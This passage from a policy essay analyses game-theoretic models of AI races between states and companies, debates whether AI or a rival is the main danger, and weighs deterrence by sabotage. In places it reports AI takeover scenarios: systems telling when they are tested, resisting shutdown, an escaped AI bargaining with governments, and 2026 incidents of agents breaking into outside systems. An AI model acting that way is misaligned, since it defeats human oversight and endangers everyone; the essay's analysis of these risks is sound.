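If B races, A faces a 20 per cent chance of losing 100 whatever it does. Racing too gives A an 80 per cent chance of a prize worth 5 on average, which adds 4, so A gets −16 by racing and −20 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −12 by racing alone. A therefore does best by matching B, which makes this an assurance game.

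If the catastrophe is ten times worse, everyone loses 1,000 when it happens. When B races, A then gets −196 by racing and −200 by holding back. Racing is still better for A by 4 points, as before, because the larger loss lowers both payoffs equally. So if A is certain that B will race, A will race however bad the catastrophe would be.

However, few rivals are certain that the other will race. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, A should hold back when it thinks B is more than 25 per cent likely to do so. If the loss would be 1,000, that threshold falls to about 2 per cent, because racing alone is now so much worse for A than both holding back. So a worse catastrophe can slow the race a great deal, even though it doesn't change A's best reply to a rival that is sure to race.

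Another assumption in the calculation was that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer instead raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 30 per cent, A gets −26.5 by joining the race and −20 by holding back, so A should hold back even if B races. The worse the catastrophe, the smaller the increase in risk needed to make holding back the better choice for A.

| Cost of catastrophe | Chance that B holds back above which A should too, if a second racer adds no risk | Extra risk from a second racer above which A should hold back even if B races |
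|---|---|---|
| 30 | A should always race | 11.4 percentage points |
| 100 | 25% | 3.8 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.4 percentage points |

A more likely catastrophe has a different effect from a worse one. At a 20 per cent risk, joining the race is worth 4 to A, but at a 90 per cent risk it is worth only 0.5, because A would rarely survive to enjoy the prize. A small cost of racing, which the example leaves out, would then be enough to deter A from joining.

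### A loss that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes the strongest case that a greater danger won't slow an AI race. Tan, a finance scholar, models two states deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper treats as AI that can do all human cognitive work at superhuman speed. Deploying it has a cost, and there is a certain probability that the system is safe. If it is safe, the first state to deploy takes nearly the whole prize. If it isn't, both states suffer the same loss.

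Suppose the leader spends 10 to deploy a system that has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If the prize is worth *V*, the leader expects 0.8*V* − 20 − 10 and the follower expects −20. The leader does better than the follower if *V* is above 12.5, but expects a net gain only if *V* is above 37.5. Between those values, both states rush to deploy a system from which they expect to lose. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

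If the catastrophe costs 1,000, each state still rushes once the prize passes 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 262.5. The suicide region between these two values therefore grows as the catastrophe gets worse. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until the prize reached 512.5, compared with 62.5 in the original case. A lower chance that the system is safe does delay the race somewhat, because each state is less likely to collect the prize. If that chance is 50 per cent, the states wait until the prize reaches 20.

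The result depends on what one state expects the other to do if it holds back. Tan assumes that if one state doesn't deploy, the other immediately deploys a system just as dangerous. This is the right-hand column of the table for A and B, where B races whatever A does. Tan contrasts this with a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. The states in that model choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate.

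A state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to rush. Suppose it gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. Its expected loss is 20 if it deploys first and 30 if its rival does, so it would rather deploy first however small the prize. Tan calls this extra incentive a saviour premium. The premium grows with the harm a catastrophe would do, so the states that race hardest are those that worry most about a disaster and least trust their rivals to prevent one.

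Tan expects a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, to change little unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, because it would mainly raise estimates of a loss that cancels out. Tan overlooks what each side may learn about the other. If a disaster visibly frightened both governments, each might start to think the other would hold back. The numbers for A and B show how much difference a small chance of restraint can make.

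Tan recommends changing the payoffs in two ways. First, each state would deposit money in advance and forfeit it if it deployed an uncertified system. The required deposit is twice the loss a catastrophe would cause one state, which Tan admits nobody could pay, though a smaller deposit would still delay deployment. Second, the winner would share the prize with the loser. In the example, states rush at 12.5, and guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent of the prize would raise that point to 62.5, where the planner would put it. Inspections would help while both states were far from AGI, but a state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

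As evidence, Tan points out that the race between the US and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. That fits the model, but the same thing could have happened if the leaders didn't believe the warnings.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that companies may race for a prize with a negative expected value, but only when the market is above a critical size. In the model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed and the danger rises, so mergers would make the race safer in some circumstances.

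### When holding back is in a state's interest

In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the race slows when the potential catastrophe is worse. Two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. Each can race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if a pausing state wins, there is none. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much the loser keeps.

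Their formulas give two thresholds for a pair of equally capable states. Above the lower one, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. The table gives each threshold as the harm of a catastrophe divided by the benefit of a safe victory.

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
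| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states play an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. They race below both thresholds. A smaller prize for the winner makes pausing easier, as in Tan's model. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also makes pausing easier, because a state that races can't count on its extra speed to win.

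The outcome changes if one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. With the values in the first row of the table, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up if a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. Above 3.6, the only stable outcome is for both to pause. Equal states reach that point only at 8.9, so an uneven race would be easier to stop.

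In this model, pausing alone lowers the risk only slightly. When two equal states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. When one pauses, the racer wins about 82 per cent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls to about 12.3 per cent. If a catastrophe is more than 8.9 times as bad as victory is good, that reduction of 2.7 percentage points is worth more to the pausing state than its best chance of winning.

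The pausing state still wins the other 18 per cent of the time, and even when both states pause, one of them goes on to build a perfectly safe superintelligence. The paper's "moratorium" is therefore closer to careful development than to a halt. If a state that paused alone had no chance of winning, the risk would stay at 15 per cent and the loss would cancel out, as it does for Tan. So the higher thresholds in the table don't apply to a state deciding whether to stop work altogether.

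The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 per cent or more. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states are coming to see a catastrophe as more damaging, citing open letters by experts, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international summit at Bletchley Park that year. These are weak evidence of what governments would give up, because declarations require little of them, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

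### Companies that can change speed

States deploy only once in Tan's model and choose only once in Roussel and colleagues' model. Real developers can slow down, see what happens and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built a model that allows this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development.

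Two companies each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than AI capability does in a full race. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced company's AI is no more capable than safety research can handle. Once its capability exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its competitor's grows.

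Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger with a hazard rate. A rate of 0.5 means roughly a 39 per cent chance of disaster in one unit of time. In one of their examples, a racing company's capability grows twice as fast as safety research. Each unit of a company's own capability adds 2 to its profit growth, and each unit of its competitor's subtracts 1. If both companies slow to the speed of safety research, each loses 0.5 in profit growth. A company that slows while its competitor keeps racing loses 1. The outcome depends on where the hazard rate falls relative to these two figures.

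- Below a hazard rate of 0.5, the companies race, because the growth is worth more to them than the safety.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, as in an assurance game.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and racing is not, because a company that is ahead gains by slowing down even if its competitor doesn't.

At a hazard rate of 0.9, pacing from the start is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit, and racing is worth about 0.34. But if one company is slightly ahead and its competitor is determined to race, the leader gets slightly less from slowing down for a while (0.3396) than from racing at once (0.3448). So the leader races, although both companies would be better off if both paced.

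A leading company can reduce the risk by slowing down, because the risk depends on the most advanced AI in existence, which belongs to that company while it is ahead. But if two companies are level and only one slows, the other moves ahead and its AI determines the risk. As in Tan's cancellation, the slower company loses profits without making anyone safer.

A greater danger can also make pausing less attractive if the danger has already built up. AI that is far beyond what safety research can handle stays dangerous during a pause, and a long wait sacrifices a lot of growth. Once AI is far enough ahead of safety research, both companies keep racing, even if they would have paced from an earlier point. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, but the companies may still race even when research nearly keeps up with a full race.

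Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, a company's new AI stays hidden for a fixed time before release, and its competitor can respond only afterwards. With a constant hazard rate of 0.9 and the other figures as before, each company paces only because cheating would start a race. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, this threat is enough if a cheat's profits would be no more than about 84 per cent above their pacing level by the time the competitor's response reached the market. With a longer delay, a company would gain by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by reporting progress before release. At a hazard rate of 1 or more, pacing can survive any delay, though in this version racing also remains possible however high the danger.

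The companies in this model care only about profit, so human extinction matters no more to them than bankruptcy. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies with any concern for other people's losses would find pacing easier. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that hidden AI is harmless until its release. This understates the danger of secrecy, because a developer can lose control of a system it uses only internally.

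### Why the models disagree

| Model | What gets worse | What one side's restraint does to the risk | Does the race slow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The cost of a disaster | Lowers it if that side wins | Yes |
| Stafford and colleagues | The chance of disaster from each use | Lowers it, and gives time to learn | At certain levels |
| Tan | The cost of a disaster | Nothing, because the rival deploys at once | No, and it speeds up if each side thinks itself safer |
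| Roussel and colleagues | The cost of a disaster | Lowers it slightly | Yes, above a threshold |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The chance of disaster over time | Lowers it if that side is ahead | Yes, above a threshold |

Each model's conclusion follows from its assumptions. The most important difference, shown in the third column, is how much one side's restraint changes the overall risk. A single developer's restraint changes it less when there are many racers, so a crowded race comes closer to Tan's case. Tan also assumes that each state is sure its rival will go ahead, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can reward restraint and punish racing.

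Researchers could measure some of the other quantities the models assume. Nearly every model of the race depends on how much a developer gains by cutting corners, which researchers could estimate from companies' records of the time and computing power their safety work takes. They could partly estimate how much the winner keeps from how long competitors take to match a new AI model and how much those competitors earn afterwards. Askell and colleagues' point about successful latecomers would weaken the winner-takes-all assumption for companies, but it applies less to states, because nobody can measure a decisive military advantage before someone has it. Evaluators with access to the companies could also record how long AI models remain hidden before release.

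One side's effect on the chance of catastrophe is much harder to measure, because no catastrophe has happened. Respondents to surveys like the one Roussel and colleagues cite estimate how likely a catastrophe is overall, so a developer can't learn from these estimates what its own restraint would achieve. It would be more useful to ask respondents for the chance of catastrophe if all the leading developers race, and again if one of them stops. Records of smaller accidents could also show whether cautious developers have fewer, though such accidents may not have the same causes as a catastrophe.

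How bad a catastrophe would be is partly a value judgment, but beyond a certain point the exact size of the harm matters little. In the example of A and B, with the harm set at 10,000, A should hold back against a racing rival if its own racing adds more than 0.04 percentage points to the risk. For someone who thinks human extinction is that much worse than losing the race, A's choice depends almost entirely on whether joining the race raises the risk at all. Joining could even lower the risk if A is more careful than B and B would otherwise win.

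## Is AI the common danger, or is the rival?

Most models of AI races assume that both sides face the same danger and agree on what it is. In 2026, governments and researchers disagree about the danger. Some think AI systems themselves threaten everyone, while others are more afraid of a rival who controls them.

### An unusual kind of enemy

AI developers are creating the danger themselves, and the same systems could bring them great wealth and military power. By contrast, Britain and the Soviet Union allied in 1941 against a German army that neither had built and whose advance could by then benefit neither of them.

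An AI system becomes an external threat only if it escapes human control, and by then it may be too late to cooperate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that people could stop an AI system only before it became a hostile superintelligence. An escaped system might also divide its enemies. The paper quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such a system could send its source code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Hitler's pact with Stalin in 1939 similarly divided the countries that Germany threatened.

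Nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins, either. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that governments specify thresholds at which automated AI research would probably pose severe risks, so that companies could move resources away from the riskiest work. Until someone sets such thresholds, rivals are like the students who had to buy poker chips without knowing how many would keep them safe. The danger from military AI is just as unclear. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US-funded broadcaster VOA that there are still no concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. He expects fatal mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

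### The case that AI is the common danger

The case for AI as the common danger begins with the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Developers train systems by rewarding behaviour, but rewards only approximate what people want, and many goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A system may therefore behave well in the laboratory and badly outside it, and recent systems can often tell when someone is testing them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist control, even without hostility towards people.

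This argument applies no matter who built the system. One that escaped from an American laboratory would threaten China too, so neither country has an interest in the other losing control. Rendall and colleagues point to a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think countries could share solutions to the alignment problem for the same reason, even if they agreed on nothing else.

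Winning the race would not end the danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take over.
- A group that controls obedient AI uses it to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from building such AI.
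- Rapid disruption weakens one part of society after another until they collapse.
- People hand over power to AI gradually, because each firm or government that does so gains an advantage.

Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first of the five. Any of them could also happen years after the race ended, when AI would be even more powerful.

By the end of 2026, some government bodies were taking loss of control seriously. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The institute said it "remain[ed] highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. According to the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute also found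 "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems. This claim about missing evidence is easier to defend than a forecast of disaster.

Britain's domestic security service had been more guarded a year earlier. In October 2025 its head, Sir Ken McCallum, listed AI systems that evade human control as a potential future risk, according to the House of Lords Library. He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the danger of hype and was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

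The widest official review of the evidence is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Its first edition, in January 2025, found that some experts considered loss of control implausible and others considered it likely. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explained in October why the report was being updated early. Between January and August, the length of software and research tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours. These figures show that capability is rising quickly, but they don't show what a more capable system would do.

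Many serious people remain unconvinced that AI is a common danger. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and germ warfare still turned out to be a real risk. Their reply is fair, but it shows only that the danger is possible. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident about the danger either way.

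The disagreement is an obstacle to cooperation. A government can be sure that it has a hostile rival, but it has only a disputed estimate of what AI will do.

### The case that the rival is the danger

The opposing argument is about what AI could do for whoever controls it. Its central idea is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a technological lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the argument, say it assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is feasible soon, that sole control of AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing for it or will be.

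*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives examples of what such a lead might provide. A cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure would let its owner subdue rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A system that located every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or a reliable missile defence, would remove that deterrence, and the country that had it could then dictate terms. An authoritarian government might also use AI surveillance to make its rule permanent.

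People who hold this view can point to China's present conduct rather than forecasts. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in November 2026 that Beijing had kept up cyber operations against American infrastructure despite a series of summits. The commission also found AI-enhanced campaigns to influence the American public, Gertz writes in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*. In the same report, it said the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). The commission has long taken a hard line on China, and in 2024 it proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first.

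Senior American officials share much of this view. When Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of the White House's AI task force in October 2026, he said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the United States deal with the other risks, as The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) reported. He had already rejected calls for a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). On 19 November President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly warned that such rules could hold the country back in its race with China.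 He also called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements".

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more weight to the shared danger. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries should guard against common risks and keep "human judgment firmly in command" but "harbor no illusions" about their differences. He treated the danger as something to manage while the competition goes on.

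### Relative gains

These statements reflect an old idea in the study of international relations. Because no world government protects them, states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with their rivals. A state may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if the other side would benefit more and might later use that advantage against it.

In 1988, the political scientist Joseph Grieco proposed a formula for how a state values a deal when it also cares how much its partner gains. If the deal gives the state *V* and its partner *W*, the state values it at *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *k* measures how much it worries about the gap. Suppose an agreement to slow AI development would be worth 6 to the United States and 10 to China, because China is behind and would have time to catch up. If *k* is 1, the United States values the deal at 6 − 4 = 2 and accepts. If *k* is 2,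 it values the deal at 6 − 8 = −2 and refuses.

Suppose the agreement also cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each country. Both countries then gain another 10, so the deal is worth 16 to the United States and 20 to the other country, and the gap is still 4. With *k* at 2, the United States now values the deal at 8 and accepts. It would refuse only if *k* were above 4. A shared danger can therefore outweigh concern about relative gains, because reducing it benefits both countries equally.

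The governments have to believe in the danger, though. If American officials thought the agreement would reduce the risk by only 1 percentage point, they would value it at 7 − 8 = −1 and refuse. A state that cared only about the gap between the two countries would not mind a catastrophe that ruined both equally. Officials who talk mainly about who is ahead are closer to that position than officials who talk about survival, though real governments do not go that far.

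### Keeping a lead in order to be careful

Some people who take the danger from AI seriously still want their own country to stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by pausing to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Fist and colleagues likewise recommend extending the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations. A country twelve months ahead could spend six months on safety and still finish first, but a country one month ahead could not. This reasoning fits race models in which a leader takes fewer precautions when it sees a competitor close behind.

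Rendall and colleagues question each step of Aschenbrenner's plan. For it to work, China would have to let the United States build superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. The United States would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on such power could produce a dictator in the United States.

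A lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale on which only the fifth level would reliably stop a top-priority attack by a powerful state. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. A state that is behind could steal a model, or train its own on answers from a competitor's. Advocates of a lead can reply that a stolen model still needs chips to run. The US-China commission says China remains well behind in computing power, mainly because of American export controls. Those controls protect a lead better than secrets that a spy could copy.

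It is also unclear how large a lead would have to be to matter. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems and still give no decisive advantage over a country a few months behind. Fearon thinks nuclear forces could survive through countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

### What China says

If China is not racing, much of the case for an American race disappears. In public, President Xi Jinping talks about AI mainly as a benefit that every country should share. At the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit he proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and said AI should be a "public good for the international community", according to China's official news agency Xinhua. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) describes this as part of an effort to present China as an alternative to the United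 States. In Shanghai in July 2026 he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

The main danger in these speeches is being left behind, so they express the lagging side's worry about relative gains. Xi has also spoken of the danger from AI itself. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes his statement in Washington, published by the Chinese Communist Party's international department, that AI must be "always under human control". Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and several colleagues met Bengio and other Western researchers in Beijing, and together they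 declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. They rely partly on the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that people and organisations linked to the United States had almost entirely created the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying came from technology companies, which benefit from it. But Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China does and says in public. The Soviet breach of the germ weapons ban showed that public statements are weak evidence about a secret programme.

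### When the rival is the common enemy

The common enemy that brings people together can be a foreign rival instead of AI, just as it was an opposing group in Bornstein's experiments. People united by a rival then cooperate on the race against it.

Rivalry with China seems to unite American politicians more readily than AI risk does. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects majorities in both parties to support tighter controls on chip exports to China, but thinks a president's veto would probably stop a strong AI safety law. Allies are cooperating more closely too. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reported that on 15 November 2026 the United States, India, Japan, Britain and six other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. OpenAI has also used the rivalry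 to argue against some regulation, telling the US government that certain rules, such as limits on using copyrighted material, would hurt the country's chances against China.

If China responded the same way, both countries would spend more and check less, and neither would gain on the other. Each would have better evidence that the other was racing.

A rival's unifying effect has limits. Belfast residents who felt more threatened by the other community gave no more to their own. The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a country united to win a race. Wiblin also reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He favours export controls partly because they would strengthen the American position in negotiating an AI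 treaty with China, so some of the cooperation against China could later help the two countries cooperate.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks urged companies and nations to cooperate and end competitive pressures. Two years later, he proposed a different course in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They still worried about a shared danger, and wrote that if people let AI systems carry out AI research at full speed without human involvement, losing control would be the default outcome. But they doubted that governments would hold back voluntarily, because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

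Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". They compare this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

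Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state tried to build AI that would let it dominate the others, they would sabotage the project, and because every state would know this, none would start. The others would be in danger if the project succeeded and also if its builders lost control. Their response could escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what the project was doing, and insiders or hackers could then quietly corrupt its training. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

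A threat of sabotage can deter a state even if the sabotage might fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project costs a state 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of winning a dominance worth 1,000, so the state expects to gain 200. If its rival can wreck the project with probability *s*, the expected gain falls to 300(1 − *s*) − 100, which is negative once *s* is above two-thirds.

The state must also believe that the rival would act. Suppose the state's project has a 30 per cent chance of success, and the rival would lose 1,000 if it succeeded, an expected loss of 300. A cyberattack that stopped the project would be worthwhile if the rival lost only 50 to retaliation. A missile strike with a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, in which the rival would lose 10,000, has an expected loss of 1,000, so the rival would do better to let the project continue. With these numbers, deterrence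 works only while cyberattacks can stop the project.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that cyberattacks on a rival's AI project will stop working, because a state-backed project would have strong security and could use many AI systems to fix its software. If missiles were the only option left, a mistaken belief that the other side was training a forbidden system in a data centre could lead to nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research, unless an intelligence explosion was plainly under way. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

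Hendrycks and colleagues consider missile strikes probably unnecessary. They also think a data centre is harder to defend than it might seem, because burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the project open to insiders and hackers. To prevent misunderstandings, they want states to make clear to each other how their retaliation would escalate, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They model that agreement on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their defences to keep each other vulnerable. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002.

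These measures require rivals to talk, open their data centres to some inspection and keep promises. So although Hendrycks and colleagues say that deterrence needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, stable deterrence needs a good deal of cooperation. It also needs the two sides to share a belief about the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM works only if the main parties already believe in it.

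Sabotage will also become harder over time, because better algorithms and chips will eventually allow developers to train dangerous systems without a few huge data centres, leaving saboteurs with no obvious target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence only to delay dangerous AI. They still think it deserves study, because racing also raises the risk of nuclear war and they cannot say which course is riskier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a deterrence regime may arise by default, either through attacks or because fear of them leads states to police themselves.

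### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their main argument only on what is good for the country that races. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise two of its payoffs.

| What A and B do | A's payoff, according to supporters of racing | A's payoff, after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 |

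Racing makes all five kinds of catastrophe more likely, which lowers the payoff when both sides race. It also wastes safety research. Much of that research aims to find out when a system is too dangerous to build or release, and the answer is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Laws and public debate also take time, and powerful AI can't speed them up much.

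A decisive strategic advantage is doubtful, which lowers the payoff for racing alone. Theft, sabotage and the difficulty of getting far enough ahead all make one harder to win. An intelligence explosion might produce the necessary lead, but it would also raise the chance that nobody controls the result.

The revised payoffs weaken the case for racing less than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. They are right that racing is no longer better for A in every case, but it is never worse. If B holds back, A gets 3 whether or not it races. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So even a small chance that B will race gives A a reason to race too.

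Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stronger point is that A's choice affects B's. Suppose B is sure to race if it sees A racing. A then gets 1 by racing. If A holds back, its expected payoff is 3 times the chance that B also holds back, so restraint is better if that chance is above one in three, compared with two in three under the original payoffs. These fractions are only illustrative, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attach meaning only to the order of their payoffs, but they show that the worse the outcome of a race, the more risk it is worth taking that the rival won't hold back. They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will.

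They also accept that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, and A should hold back even if B races. The two sides of the wider dispute differ on the same judgment, since people who would rather die than live under the rival will put that payoff above 0.

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between countries and anyone could download many of the leading models. That argument is weaker for the United States since Trump set up a task force to keep the country in the lead. A single discovery about Chinese policy could also overturn this part of their case.

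### What evidence would change minds

Faster progress in AI would support both sides' arguments, so it would not settle the dispute. If AI systems soon do most AI research and progress speeds up sharply, people are more likely to lose control of AI, but a small national lead is also more likely to become decisive. Fist and colleagues think the evidence supports rapid progress towards automated AI research but leaves it unclear how much this will accelerate AI. If automation turned out to make little difference to the pace, both fears would weaken.

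Evidence about whether people can control AI would better show which side is right. If researchers showed that their safety methods kept working as systems became much more capable, fear of AI itself should fall and fear of what a rival could do with obedient AI should rise, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge. The UK AI Security Institute could not find such evidence. Repeated failures of control that also hurt the system's owners would support the view that AI is the common danger. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, are evidence of this kind, though the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

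Supporters of keeping a lead should change their minds if leads regularly disappeared within months, or if the leading country never used one to be more careful. Opponents of racing should change theirs if China closed off its research, stopped its companies from releasing open models and put its best scientists into a secret state programme. The case for deterrence depends on whether a state can detect a forbidden project and stop it without missiles. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 after it had damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It delayed Iran's programme without ending it, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

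## Have AI companies managed to slow down together?

The leading American AI companies are a good place to look for cooperation against a shared danger. They share a government, so none has to fear conquest by another, and their chiefs say they fear the same catastrophe. In 2026 those chiefs agreed in public that AI development should slow down, and Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some work for a time. But to slow down together, they would need a limit that binds several rivals at once, so that none falls behind by keeping to it, and no such limit existed at the beginning of December 2026.

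### Promises before the summer of 2026

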